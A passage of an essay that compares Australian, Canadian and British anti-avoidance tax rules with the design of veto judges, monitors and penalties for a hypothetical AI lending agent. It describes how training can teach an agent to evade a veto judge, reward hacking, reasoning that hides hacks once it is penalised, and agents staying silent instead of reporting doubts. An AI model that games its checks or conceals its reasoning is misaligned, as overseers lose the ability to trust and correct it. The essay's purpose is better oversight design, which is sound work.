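Few legislatures could replace a whole tax code with broad principles, so many have kept their detailed rules and added a general anti-abuse rule (GAAR). A GAAR lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that satisfies every specific rule but still abuses them. It limits taxpayers' freedom to reduce their taxes by any lawful means, a freedom that *GAARs and the Nexus between Statutory Interpretation and Legislative Drafting* (Avi-Yonah and Pichhadze, 2017) describes as well established.

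A GAAR also goes further than purposive interpretation. A court that reads a tax relief by its purpose may conclude that the relief never covered the taxpayer's scheme. Under a GAAR, the court can accept that the relief covered the scheme and still deny the benefit.

An AI developer could do something similar by adding a second judge that can veto plans the first judge has approved. The developer would have to decide how broad the veto should be and how to handle doubtful cases. Australia, Canada and Britain have answered these questions differently in their tax law.

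### Australia's choice principle

Section 260 of Australia's 1936 income tax act made an arrangement void against the tax authority if it had the purpose or effect of avoiding tax in any way. Read literally, this would have covered ordinary family decisions, such as giving shares to a spouse who pays a lower rate. In 1958 the Privy Council, then Australia's final court of appeal, limited the section to arrangements whose form showed that people had adopted them to avoid tax. The section did not apply to arrangements that could be explained as ordinary business or family dealings.

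Australia's High Court narrowed section 260 further. In Mullens (1976), a stockbroking firm bought new shares in an oil exploration company under an arrangement that let it pass the shares on to another investor. It claimed a deduction meant for investors in oil exploration. The court allowed the deduction because the firm had met the conditions for it, and held that section 260 could not take away a benefit that the act itself offered. A year later, the court let university students use an income-averaging rule for farmers because they had bought tiny interests in farming trusts.

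Lawyers call this the choice principle. It made the general rule useless where it was most needed, because a taxpayer who had carefully met a specific rule was safe from section 260. The section was also weak because it only allowed a court to disregard a scheme, and sometimes nothing taxable remained once the court had done so.

Parliament replaced section 260 with Part IVA in 1981. The tax authority now identifies a scheme and works out the tax benefit by comparing the scheme with what the taxpayer would otherwise have done. Courts then ask whether a reasonable person would conclude that someone entered the scheme mainly to get that benefit. They must consider eight factors, including the scheme's timing, its form and substance, and its real financial effects. If the scheme fails this test, the authority can cancel the benefit and tax the taxpayer as if the alternative had happened.

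The new rule worked in the Spotless case in 1996. A company had deposited about A$40 million in the Cook Islands at a lower interest rate than Australian banks offered, and the deposit was the better investment only after tax. The High Court upheld the cancellation of the tax benefit.

Taxpayers then challenged the comparison. Some argued successfully that without the scheme they would have done nothing, because the tax on the obvious alternative would have been too high. If so, the scheme had saved them no tax. In 2013 Parliament told courts to ignore the tax cost when working out what the taxpayer would otherwise have done.

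### Canada's three questions

Canada's Supreme Court refused in 1984 to reject transactions simply because they had no business purpose, and Parliament responded with a GAAR in 1988. The Supreme Court explained how to apply it in Canada Trustco, in 2005. Courts ask three questions:

1. Did the taxpayer get a tax benefit?
2. Did the benefit come from an avoidance transaction, meaning one that the taxpayer undertook mainly to get it?
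3. Did the transaction abuse the provisions the taxpayer relied on by defeating their purpose?

The taxpayer has to disprove that there was a tax benefit and an avoidance transaction. The government has to prove that the transaction was abusive, and the taxpayer wins if this is unclear.

Canada Trustco, a mortgage company, bought truck trailers for C$120 million, leased them back to the seller through another company, and claimed deductions for their depreciation. Payments from other parties covered most of its risk. The Supreme Court found no abuse, because Parliament had tied the deduction to the price a buyer paid, not the risk it took.

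The taxpayer lost in Copthorne, in 2011. A Canadian company can return its shareholders' investment to them tax-free. When investors put money into a parent company that then invests it in a subsidiary, both companies count it as shareholder investment. If the two merge, the law cancels the subsidiary's count. The owners in this case first turned the parent and subsidiary into sister companies, and then merged them. This preserved a second count of about C$67 million. The Court unanimously found that the extra step defeated the purpose of the cancellation.

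The 2023 case Deans Knight resembled the orphan subsidiary. A struggling drug company had about C$90 million of unused losses and other deductions. A new owner normally cannot use such losses against profits from a different business, and the legal test for a new owner is who holds enough votes to elect the board. An investment firm agreed to pay for most of the company's value without taking a majority of the votes. The contract heavily restricted what the company could do without the firm's consent. The firm then found a new use for the company, which raised C$100 million from the public, invested it in bonds, and deducted the old losses from the income.

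The Court ruled seven to one against the company. The majority held that the investment firm had obtained the functional equivalent of control. Justice Suzanne Côté dissented, arguing that Parliament had deliberately chosen a test based on votes and that the majority had in effect replaced it with a different one.

Parliament strengthened the rule in 2024. A transaction now counts as an avoidance transaction if the tax benefit was one of its main purposes, even if not the primary one. A significant lack of economic substance now tends to indicate abuse but does not prove it. Parliament also added a penalty and gave the tax authority three more years to reopen most cases.

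### The British reasonableness test

Britain's rule is deliberately narrow. In December 2010, the government asked Graham Aaronson, a tax barrister, to lead a study (HMRC, 2018). The study group recommended a rule aimed only at abusive schemes, and Parliament enacted a version of it in the *Finance Act 2013*.

An arrangement is abusive under this rule if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Pinsent Masons, a law firm, calls this a "double reasonableness" test. Judges who find a scheme unreasonable must also ask whether someone else could reasonably disagree with them, and if so, the scheme is not abusive. Judges consider whether the result fits the policy behind the tax provisions, whether the scheme includes contrived or abnormal steps, and whether its designers meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

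Before HMRC applies the rule, it normally writes to the taxpayer and considers the reply. It then asks for an opinion from an advisory panel of tax experts, three of whom hear each case. The panel is officially independent, although HMRC's commissioners appoint its members, according to the GAAR Advisory Panel's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* page. ICAS's *Dirty dozen* explains that the panel's opinions do not bind HMRC or the taxpayer, but a tribunal must take them into account. HMRC (2021) says taxpayers must also apply the rule themselves by cancelling any abusive advantage in their own returns, even if HMRC has not contacted them.

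| | Australia | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tax purpose | Dominant purpose | One of the main purposes | One of the main purposes |
| Further test | None | The transaction defeats a provision's purpose | Nobody could reasonably think it reasonable |
| Who has to prove the case | Taxpayer | Taxpayer on benefit and purpose, government on abuse | Government |

### A gift to an employee trust

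The GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice issued on 30 January 2026* (2026) applies the British test to a family property business. Shortly before the father died in 2014, the family transferred the business to a new company in exchange for shares. Two of his sons were the directors, and one of them, acting under a power of attorney, then gave the father's shares to a trust for the company's employees. There were about 2.2 million shares with a face value of £1 each. If they were worth their face value, inheritance tax at 40 percent could have come to £880,000 before allowances.

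The law exempts gifts of shares to an employee trust that controls the company. To stop families from using the exemption for themselves, it requires the trust to exclude the company's owners and their relatives, except for payments on which the relative would owe income tax. The family's trust complied with these rules. The company had no employees, so the trust could at that point benefit only the two sons, as directors, through taxable payments that it could make at any time.

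The family's representatives argued that anyone who met the conditions of the exemption was automatically acting in line with its policy. The panel rejected this argument, which is close to Australia's old choice principle, and looked for the policy in government notes from 1976. According to the notes, the exemption was for "genuine" employee trusts and not for artificial ones that merely passed wealth to the owner's children. Officials had allowed taxable payments to relatives only to keep trusts from becoming too complicated to run.

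The panel reasoned that Parliament had given up tax revenue in return for some real effect, such as employees owning a company. In this case, family members ran the same business before and after the gift.

The panel also found the trust contrived. A "protector" could remove the trustees and block large payments, and the trustees could regulate the trust's income "by any means", which would let them pass up dividends in favor of the other shareholders. The panel considered these terms normal for a family trust but abnormal for an employee trust. It concluded that the arrangement was meant to exploit the law's incomplete statement of the policy behind the exemption. All three members found the arrangement unreasonable.

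They judged only the steps that HMRC had identified. Nobody had told them of any plan to hire staff, so they assumed there was none. A family that could prove it had such a plan would have had a stronger case. It would be risky to judge an AI agent this way if it writes its own file, because it could add a hiring plan in one sentence.

### Waiting for a tribunal

HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026* (2026) was published on May 12, 2026, almost 12 years after the gift. The panel is still faster than the courts in many cases. Tax Journal (2017) noted that almost all avoidance cases decided in the previous year concerned transactions more than ten years old.

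The panel also has a wider effect than its small number of opinions suggests. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* counted 19 published opinions, but HMRC had used the panel's opinions to issue more than 3,700 notices by early 2021. Promoters sell the same scheme to many clients, so one opinion can cover hundreds of people.

For years the panel agreed with HMRC every time. BKL's *Participator loans* (2022) reports the panel's first disagreement, after nearly two dozen referrals, in a case about a company's loan to its main shareholder. That record could mean the panel is too deferential, but HMRC also has good reason to refer only its strongest cases.

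No British tribunal appears to have decided a case under the rule itself. The closest case was the First-tier Tribunal's *Wired Orthodontics Limited & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2023), which concerned another scheme that paid people in gold. The company bought £300,000 of gold for its two directors. They sold it immediately and used the money to pay the company's bill for the gold, so the company owed them £300,000, which they could draw in cash. They also promised to pay £300,000, adjusted for inflation, into a trust in 2024, and argued that this promise prevented the gold from counting as earnings. The tribunal found that they expected to get that money back as well.

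In 2017, the panel had called the scheme abnormal and contrived. HMRC relied on the GAAR only in case its ordinary arguments failed. The tribunal looked at the combined effect of the steps, as courts have done since Ramsay, and found that cash had been paid as a reward for work. Because HMRC's ordinary arguments had succeeded, the tribunal declined to consider the GAAR. Taxation's *Taxpayers had no arguable grounds for appeal* (2024) reports that a higher tribunal rejected the taxpayers' attempt to appeal in August 2024.

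Tax Journal identifies this as the first case in which HMRC relied on a panel opinion before a tribunal, ten years after the rule took effect. It suggests that taxpayers may be reluctant to appeal because they face a penalty of 60 percent of the tax if they fight the GAAR and lose. Wired Orthodontics suggests that rulings are also lacking because purposive interpretation already defeats many of the schemes the GAAR was meant to catch.

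The schemes have continued. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) summarizes a ruling against another one, which disguised pay by splitting it into two payments.

### Do companies avoid less tax?

A GAAR could reduce avoidance even if courts rarely apply it, because companies may drop schemes they think it would catch. *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) tested this by comparing companies in countries that introduced or strengthened a GAAR with companies elsewhere.

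They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies in a country with a new GAAR go from paying 20 percent of their profits in tax to paying 23 percent, while companies in other countries go from 20 to 21. The method subtracts the 1-point rise elsewhere from the 3-point rise and attributes the remaining 2 percentage points to the GAAR. Countries adopted their rules in different years, and comparing a late adopter with a country whose companies are still adjusting to an earlier rule can distort the result. A "stacked" design avoids this by building a separate comparison for each adoption and combining them.

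Cowx and Kerr found a statistically significant and economically meaningful decrease in tax avoidance. The decrease was largest among companies that had previously avoided the most tax, as one would expect if the rules were discouraging aggressive schemes. It was also largest in countries where the taxpayer has the burden of proof. It appeared among both domestic and multinational companies, and for both original and newly strengthened rules.

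*The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) studied 517 Chinese companies from 2006 to 2010 and also found less avoidance after China's rule took effect on January 1, 2008. This evidence is weaker because China cut its main corporate tax rate from 33 to 25 percent on the same day. Companies save less by avoiding tax when the rate is lower, so some might have avoided less even without the rule.

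Studies like these usually infer avoidance from a company's effective tax rate, which is its tax divided by its profit. A low rate does not prove avoidance, because a company that pays 15 percent where the official rate is 25 percent may be using an artificial scheme or claiming a research credit as the government intended. The measure can also miss avoidance. If a company with £100 million of profit leaves £40 million out of both its accounts and its tax return, it pays £15 million on £60 million instead of £25 million on £100 million, and its effective rate is 25 percent either way.

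Deterrence probably explains much of the effect, since few companies ever face a GAAR case. An agent in training loses very little when a plan is refused, so a veto has to work mainly by catching bad plans.

### A second judge with a veto

Suppose the lending company adds a veto judge that can refuse loans the first judge approved but can't approve loans the first judge rejected. This limits the damage if the veto judge works badly. If it catches nothing, the company is no worse off, as long as nobody relaxes the first judge because of it. If it is too strict, the company loses some honest loans.

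The legal cases suggest how to instruct the second judge. The company should not show it the first judge's score, because a model that sees 0.97 may treat that as a reason to approve the loan, much as the court in Mullens treated compliance with the specific rule as a reason to approve the transaction. Canadian courts work out what a provision is for before they consider whether a transaction defeats it. The company could similarly write down the purpose of each lending rule in advance, so that the agent's account of a particular loan cannot influence how the purpose is described. As in Deans Knight, the second judge should look for the functional equivalent of a prohibited loan, even if the loan has a different name and structure.

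The veto judge also needs to make different mistakes from the first judge. As with the purpose check, the same model with a new prompt would probably miss many of the same loans. A different model would help, and so would evidence the first judge lacked, such as an interview with the borrower.

### Training the agent against the veto

The company might reward the agent only for loans that pass both judges. The agent then has a reason to avoid the bad loans the veto judge catches, but also to find the ones it misses.

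Suppose that before this training, the first judge wrongly approves 1,000 bad loans of two kinds:

| Kind of bad loan | Approved by the first judge | Share the veto judge catches | Loans that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing late-night offers | 900 | 95% | 45 |
| One loan split into several | 100 | 20% | 80 |

The veto judge catches 875 of the 1,000 bad loans, or 87.5 percent, so it would score well in a test. But split loans earn more undeserved rewards than late-night offers, even though the agent makes far fewer of them, so training will tend to make split loans more common. If they replace the late-night offers completely, the same judge will catch only 20 percent of the bad loans. Lyu and colleagues used the same kind of multiplication to predict which flaws agents would exploit first.

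The training still does some good, because it discourages the late-night offers. If the veto judge missed very little and honest loans were also profitable, the agent might mostly learn to make honest loans. But the company could no longer use the veto judge to check whether this had happened, because a fall in vetoes could also mean the agent had learned to evade it.

### Keeping the veto out of training

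The company can instead train the agent on the first judge alone and use the veto judge only to screen the finished agent's loans. Training then cannot directly select for the veto judge's mistakes, although it will still select for mistakes that both judges make.

The drawback is that the agent also has no reason to stop exploiting the first judge. Suppose that 1,000 of every 10,000 approved loans are bad before training and 5,000 are bad afterward, and that the mix of bad loans stays the same. The veto judge still catches 87.5 percent of the bad loans and wrongly refuses 2 percent of the good ones, but the share of bad loans among those the company makes rises from 1.4 percent to 11.3 percent.

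The veto judge would at least give a clear warning. In this example, the share of approved loans it refuses rises from about 11 percent to 45 percent. The company could run the veto judge during training without rewarding the agent for the judge's verdicts, and stop training when refusals start to rise.

Acting on such warnings gives away a little information about the veto judge. If the company trains 20 versions of the agent and keeps the one with the fewest vetoes, it has optimized against the judge to some extent. But a choice among 20 versions conveys at most 4.3 bits (log₂ 20), while a training run with 128,000 yes-or-no verdicts could convey up to 128,000 bits. Similarly, tax advisers who study the British panel had only 19 published opinions to learn from after eight years, fewer than the number of verdicts an agent can receive in a single training step.

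Resubmission is a more serious weakness, because each rewording gives a bad loan another chance of approval. A veto should apply to the borrower's case, not just to one version of the file, and someone outside the system should have to approve any second attempt.

### Refusing doubtful plans

The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is unclear. For a veto judge that estimates the probability of abuse, it amounts to a threshold. Suppose its estimates for 10,000 approved loans turn out as follows:

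| Estimated chance of abuse | Loans | Actually abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 8,000 | 80 |
| 10% to 50% | 1,500 | 375 |
| Over 50% | 500 | 400 |

If the veto judge refuses a loan only when abuse is more likely than not, the standard that applies when the government has to prove its case, it stops 400 of the 855 abusive loans and refuses 100 good ones. If it refuses every loan with at least a 10 percent chance of abuse, it stops 775 abusive loans but refuses 1,225 good ones.

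The better threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If an abusive loan does $900 of harm and refusing a good one costs $100, the company should refuse a loan when its probability of abuse, p, is above 10 percent, because 900p is then greater than 100(1 − p). In this example, the stricter policy prevents another $337,500 of harm and costs $112,500 in refused good loans.

Cowx and Kerr's result on the burden of proof is consistent with refusing doubtful loans by default, but only by analogy, because they studied companies that could anticipate a dispute and change their plans. A taxpayer with the burden of proof has to produce documents and witnesses, and can face serious consequences for lying. But if the agent had to produce evidence that its loan was fair, it would learn which evidence the veto judge accepts. The company should therefore refuse doubtful loans by default but collect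 the evidence itself.

Britain's double reasonableness test would be a poor model here. Suppose ten reviewers examine each loan and make mistakes independently, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly accepting a bad loan. If an agent can make a loan whenever at least one reviewer finds it reasonable, a bad loan gets through 89 percent of the time. If one objection stops a loan, almost no bad loans get through. But under that rule, if each reviewer also objects to 5 percent of good loans, the panel refuses 40 percent of them. Britain chose a lenient test to protect people who plan their taxes in ordinary ways. The lending company owes its agent no such protection, but it must consider the borrowers it turns away.

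A strict threshold also helps only if the veto judge's estimates reflect its uncertainty. An arrangement unlike its training cases should produce an uncertain estimate, but models are sometimes confidently wrong about unfamiliar cases. If the judge gives a new kind of bad loan a 2 percent chance of abuse, the loan passes under either policy. The company could reduce this risk with a separate check that refuses loans too different from those it has already investigated, but this would also block useful new products until someone examined them.

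Part IVA lets the Australian tax authority tax a scheme as if the taxpayer had done something more ordinary, and British law requires such adjustments to be just and reasonable. The lending company could similarly replace a vetoed offer with a standard loan that has a fixed fee and two screens of terms, after checking that the borrower can afford it. A mistaken veto would then do less harm to borrowers, so the company could use a stricter threshold.

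## Tests of motive, disclosure and penalties

The Australian, Canadian and British general anti-avoidance rules all depend partly on why the taxpayer acted. Nobody can observe a motive, and a well-advised taxpayer will not admit to acting to avoid tax, so courts infer the motive from what people did and what else they could have done. Tax authorities also make people report avoidance schemes and fine those who sell them.

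### How courts infer a motive

British companies can normally deduct the interest they pay on loans, but not if a main purpose of borrowing was to get a tax advantage. In the JTI Acquisition case, an American group set up a British company to buy an American business and lent it part of the price. The company's directors could truthfully say that it borrowed to make a commercial purchase. The tax publisher Ross Martin reports that the Court of Appeal still refused the deduction in 2024, because the group's wider strategy was to secure a tax advantage. Someone had to borrow to make the purchase, but that did not explain why the borrower had to be a British company. A tribunal reached a similar result that year for a company in the Syngenta group.

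Advisers know that courts look for a business reason, so they supply one. In 1989 the investment bank Merrill Lynch proposed a partnership to Colgate-Palmolive, the consumer goods company, that would produce a paper loss of about $100 million to cancel a capital gain. Colgate's staff worried that the plan had no business purpose, and in the final version the partnership also bought back some of Colgate's debt. The partnership created the loss by buying $205 million of bank notes and selling most of them 24 days later. The American courts rejected the paper loss. Buying back debt may have been useful to Colgate, but it was not a reason to buy the notes and quickly sell them.

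A motive that exists only on paper usually explains a scheme as a whole better than it explains each step, so a court can test it by asking what each step contributed to the stated aim. Australia goes further with a reasonable-person test that disregards what the taxpayer was actually thinking.

### Making people report schemes

A tax authority cannot examine the motive behind a scheme it does not know about, so Britain introduced the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) regime in 2004. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) explains that the promoter, who designs or sells the scheme, must normally report it if a tax advantage is one of its main expected benefits and it matches at least one "hallmark." A hallmark is a description that a promoter should be able to recognize while developing the scheme, such as an unusually high fee or a wish to keep the details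 from HMRC. The client must report the scheme instead if the promoter is abroad and does not report it, or is a lawyer bound by confidentiality.

American taxpayers must file a form when they take part in a "reportable transaction." These include transactions the tax authority has listed as abusive, and deals with suspicious terms, such as a requirement to keep the adviser's advice secret or a promise to refund the fee if the tax benefit fails. Advisers must also report these transactions and keep lists of their clients. In the European Union, a 2018 directive called DAC6 covers cross-border arrangements. Advisers usually have 30 days to report an arrangement that matches a hallmark, which is a warning sign listed in the directive, and the member states share the reports.

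Officials use hallmarks to decide where to look, which lets lawmakers close a loophole before many people have used it. Hallmarks don't determine whether a scheme is abusive.

### What disclosure changed

Disclosure helped the British government change the law. According to the National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance*, HMRC initiated 93 changes to tax law after DOTAS began. But promoters were still disclosing more than 100 new schemes a year, and the auditors found no evidence that people were using avoidance schemes less.

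The number of disclosures later fell to zero. The first four figures below are annual counts from Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013) and Hubbard's *This week's opinion* (2023). The last figure also comes from Hubbard.

| Period | Schemes disclosed |
|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 587 |
| 2009–10 | 116 |
| Year to September 2012 | 121 |
| Year to September 2013 | 77 |
| After January 2021, up to June 2023 | 0 |

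People kept using the schemes. Tax Journal's *Avoidance schemes on the rise* reports that the number of users grew from 22,000 to 30,000 in the five years to 2018–19. ICAEW's *HMRC releases tax avoidance scheme summary* describes a decline after a peak in 2017–18, but HMRC counted about 36,000 users in 2022–23. By 2018–19, 98 percent of the market consisted of disguised remuneration, in which workers receive most of their pay as loans or other supposedly untaxed payments. HMRC's *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes* lists 113 such schemes that promoters disclosed between 2004 and 2014, and none in the next five years.

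Disclosure looks more effective when measured by the money lost. HMRC estimates that schemes marketed to individuals cost £1.5 billion in 2005–06 and now cost about £0.5 billion a year. It reports that large businesses and reputable advisers have mostly left the market, which now consists of 20 to 30 promoters, some offshore. Disclosure probably contributed to this decline, although Hubbard considers it only one of several causes. Those who left were the most willing to follow a disclosure rule, and the remaining promoters redesign their schemes to avoid the hallmarks or make weak arguments that the hallmarks do not apply.

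Since 2014, HMRC has also been able to make users of a disclosed scheme pay the disputed tax immediately instead of after a court case, which gave promoters another reason not to disclose schemes. HMRC issued fewer scheme numbers each year after the change, but disclosures had already been falling for a decade, so the new rule cannot explain the whole decline.

### Fining promoters and enablers

A promoter earns the fee whether or not the scheme works, so penalties on clients don't affect the promoter directly. Since 2017 Britain has been able to fine people who enabled an abusive scheme an amount equal to what they earned from it, once a court or settlement defeats the scheme. The advisory panel's July 2026 opinion on disguised pay, published by HMRC, came from an enablers case.

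HMRC can also order promoters to stop selling a scheme. By the end of 2024 it had issued 21 penalties, totaling more than £41 million, to promoters who ignored such orders. It had separately forced promoters to register 48 schemes under DOTAS. HMRC's *Tax avoidance promoter fined £1 million* describes a penalty against Hyrax, a company that failed to disclose a disguised remuneration scheme. The scheme was the successor to one called K2.

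In 2025 the government proposed making failure to disclose a crime regardless of intent, punishable by up to two years in prison. RPC's *Tax Bites* (2026) reports that since March 18, 2026, HMRC has been able to impose disclosure penalties without first applying to a tribunal. According to Tax Adviser's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance*, the Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body, supports strong action against promoters but wants oversight of how HMRC uses its powers. HMRC does make mistakes; in a 2026 case listed by Tax Journal, the advisory firm Property 118 won an appeal against HMRC's decision to give its arrangements DOTAS numbers.

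HMRC wins most of the avoidance cases that reach a decision. In 2024–25 it won 31 of the 37 cases (84 percent) in which avoidance was the main issue, and 37 of 43 when procedural and disclosure cases are included. For the year before, Ross Martin's *Tax avoidance litigation league table* gives 18 wins in the 23 cases in which avoidance was the main issue. The JTI dispute appears in both years because the lists count each decision, including decisions on appeal. HMRC's losses in 2024–25 included a case about an inheritance tax scheme based on a loan against the family home.

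These results cover only schemes that HMRC found and chose to fight. If it challenges one scheme in three and wins 84 percent of the time, a client has a 28 percent chance of losing. The client in the earlier example, whose scheme saves £100,000, gains on average as long as that chance is below 60 percent. Even if HMRC won almost every case, it would not deter this client unless it also challenged more schemes.

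### Reading an agent's reasoning

AI developers seem to have an advantage over tax authorities in looking for motives. Tax investigators rarely find a memo that states a motive clearly, but many AI agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The lending agent might write, "The judge checks for a signature, and people sign fastest when they are tired."

Mentioning the judge doesn't prove abuse. The agent might also write, "The judge will want evidence that this borrower understands the loan, so I will ask what she expects to repay." That sentence is also about winning approval, but it leads to a better loan. Similarly, Evelyn Gregory's wish to save tax did not decide her case.

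A company that can see its agent planning to fool the judge may be tempted to lower the agent's reward for such thoughts. This can go wrong, as it did in a small training run where Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google did not use the run in any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

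During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words associated with it became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone monitoring those words would have concluded that the model was improving. The model failed to mention 11.2 percent of its hacks at the start and 36.4 percent by the end. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, the number of hacks it failed to mention roughly quadrupled.

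In a comparable run, Google hid the model's reasoning from the process that assigned rewards, and the model kept mentioning hacking about as often. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward is therefore sensible, but it may not fully protect the reasoning. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on text puzzles and penalized certain words only in its final answers, yet the penalty could still change the reasoning. A model's answer depends on the reasoning before it, so reasoning that avoids a topic tends to produce an answer that avoids it too, and training reinforces both. Similarly, a lending agent trained only on the judge's verdicts might gradually stop mentioning tired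 borrowers in its reasoning.

Researchers at Anthropic treat a model's written reasoning cautiously and combine it with other evidence. To find out whether a model overlooked a harm or knew about it and went ahead, they look at what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, and how its behavior changed in similar runs. Courts examine taxpayers in a similar way, but they can't rerun the events as researchers can.

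The lending company could run its agent 1,000 times with the usual instructions and 1,000 times with an added notice that the judge now ignores signatures. If the agent shows fourteen screens of terms in 700 of the first set of runs but only 50 of the second, it was probably using the screens to get a better rating from the judge.

### Exploitation without intent

Looking for a motive in the agent's reasoning is not enough, because the training algorithm also searches for ways to fool the judge and has no written reasoning to inspect. The algorithm reinforces whatever came before a high score, which can include innocent thoughts about an unrelated subject that happen to lead to a file the judge misreads.

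Suppose the lending agent sometimes begins an offer with a page of budgeting tips. The agent reasons, correctly, that borrowers find the tips useful. But the tips also push the total repayment onto a later screen, so more borrowers sign without seeing it, and the judge approves the signed loans. If 1 percent of offers include the tips at first, and each round of training multiplies the odds of including them by 1.1, they will appear in 54 percent of offers after 50 rounds and 99 percent after 100. The agent never has a motive to hide the repayment, and its reasoning stays as innocent as it was at the start, so the company will find no motive there.

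Rerunning the agent with a different notice may not help either. The agent includes the tips out of something like habit, so it may keep including them even when told that the judge has changed. The company would have to train a second copy of the agent with a judge without the flaw and see whether the tips still become more common.

Developers may be able to catch this kind of exploitation. Training usually changes an agent gradually, so a developer can save versions along the way and look for the point where something went wrong. With 1,000 saved versions, about ten checks are enough if each check halves the range. The developer can then fix the problem and retrain from the last good version. The reviewer doesn't have to understand every flaw, as long as unfamiliar behavior makes them unsure enough to investigate.

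The budgeting tips do not look suspicious, so a reviewer who shares the judge's blind spot will approve every version. Training can also run for a very long time, so it may find flaws that no reviewer has thought of, even if each step is small and unintelligent. Ruling out one kind of flaw gives reviewers little assurance about the others.

When the company decides whether to refuse a loan, it should therefore follow the Australian approach and ignore what the agent was actually thinking. If interviews show that borrowers who see the tips understand their loans less well, that is enough reason to remove the tips. Motive matters more when the company chooses how to fix the agent, because an agent that knows its borrowers are confused and lends anyway may need different training from one that hasn't noticed.

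### Disclosure by an agent

The lending company could write its own hallmarks. They might include a type of offer the agent has never made before, more than five screens of terms, a second loan to the same borrower within a month, or a sudden rise in the approval rate. A match would mean only that a person should look at the loan, not that the loan was bad.

DOTAS relies on promoters to recognize their own schemes, which works poorly when they don't want to. The company can avoid this problem by having separate software check its records for hallmarks. But if a match lowers the agent's reward, training will favor offers with exactly five screens. As with the veto judge, the company should keep the matches out of the reward and use them to decide which loans to investigate.

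Records may not show everything the company wants to know, such as whether the agent doubted that a borrower had understood. The company could ask the agent to report such doubts, but reporting them must not reduce its reward. Suppose a bad loan earns a reward of 10 if the agent says nothing and 0 if it reports a doubt, and the company discovers 5 percent of the unreported cases and cancels their reward. Silence then earns 9.5 on average, so training teaches the agent to be silent. British promoters had a similar incentive to stay silent once disclosure could trigger immediate tax payments.

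If reporting a doubt doesn't change the reward, the agent has no reason to hide it. But then the bad loan keeps its reward of 10, and training continues to encourage such loans until the company corrects the judge. If reporting earned a bonus, the agent could collect it by reporting trivial doubts or by making loans that gave it something to report.

### When a penalty deters

A fine takes money that a promoter could have spent on something else. For an agent in training, a penalty is only a lower reward and has no effect on exploits that nobody detects.

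Suppose an honest loan earns the agent a reward H and a loan that exploits the judge earns B. The company detects a fraction p of the exploits, and each one it detects earns −F instead of B. Exploiting the judge then earns (1 − p)B − pF on average, so honest lending pays better only if

(1 − p)B − pF < H

or equivalently

p > (B − H) / (B + F)

With H = 6 and B = 10, the table shows how large the penalty must be.

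| Share of exploits detected | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 390 |
| 0.1% | 3,990 |
| 0% | No penalty is enough |

In principle, a developer can make up for poor detection with a very large penalty, as economists have argued about fines. This may fail with an agent for several reasons.

Detection rates differ between exploits. Suppose the company detects 30 percent of confusing late-night loans but only 1 percent of loans where the agent coached the borrower through the questions. With a penalty of 30, the late-night loans earn −2 on average, while the coached loans earn 9.6 and honest lending earns 6, so the penalty moves the agent from one exploit to the other. Higher penalties did little to stop exploitation in SocioHack either.

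Large penalties also increase the harm from false alarms. Suppose the company detects 1 percent of exploits but wrongly penalizes 0.8 percent of honest loans. The penalty would have to exceed about 1,970 for honest lending to earn more than exploitation. At that level, an honest loan earns about −10 on average, so the agent does best by making no loans. If the check flags honest loans as often as exploits, no penalty can make honest lending earn more than exploitation.

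The training method can also make a large penalty no more effective than a small one if it measures rewards in standard deviations from a group's average, as Lyu and colleagues' method does. If seven of eight attempts earn the same reward and the eighth incurs a penalty, the eighth scores about −2.5 whether the penalty is 100 or 2,000, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation.

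Detection therefore matters much more than the formula suggests. In a group with four honest loans and four exploits, and the same rewards of 6 and 10, the exploits still gain on average if the company detects fewer than about 25 percent of them, however large the penalty. When it detects none of the four, they all get a full boost, and the groups with a detection cannot outweigh those boosts. Without this scaling, a 1 percent detection rate and a penalty of 400 would have been enough to cancel the exploits' advantage.

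A fine can deter a person who has only read about it, but training changes an agent mainly through penalties that the company actually applies. If the agent makes 256 loans per training step, a tenth of them exploits, and the company detects one exploit in 1,000, it penalizes the agent about once every 39 steps, and training reinforces roughly 1,000 exploits between penalties. Telling the agent about the penalty in its instructions might help, but the agent may learn to ignore the warning if the penalty almost never comes.

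Legal penalties would work more normally on the lending company, which keeps the interest and fees from the loans its agent gets past the judge. A regulator could base the company's fine on that income, much as Britain bases an enabler's fine on the enabler's earnings. The company could then compare the expected fine with the cost of interviewing more borrowers. It would still have a reason to avoid looking closely if a regulator was more likely to fine it for problems it had found and recorded than for problems it had never investigated.

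## Keeping the judge unpredictable

Regulators can deter some avoidance without punishing anyone, because advisers do not know which schemes a broad power will be used against. An AI developer could also make a judge hard to predict, such as by randomly changing its criteria or replacing it during training. But training responds to average scores, so uncertainty affects an agent differently from a taxpayer.

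### The cross-eyed javelin thrower

David Tweedie chaired Britain's Accounting Standards Board while it wrote broad principles such as FRS 5. He compared the board to a cross-eyed javelin thrower at the Olympics, who may not win but will "keep the crowd on the edge of its seats." McBarnet takes from the joke the serious point that companies may behave more cautiously than a court would have required if they cannot tell how a regulator will use a new principle.

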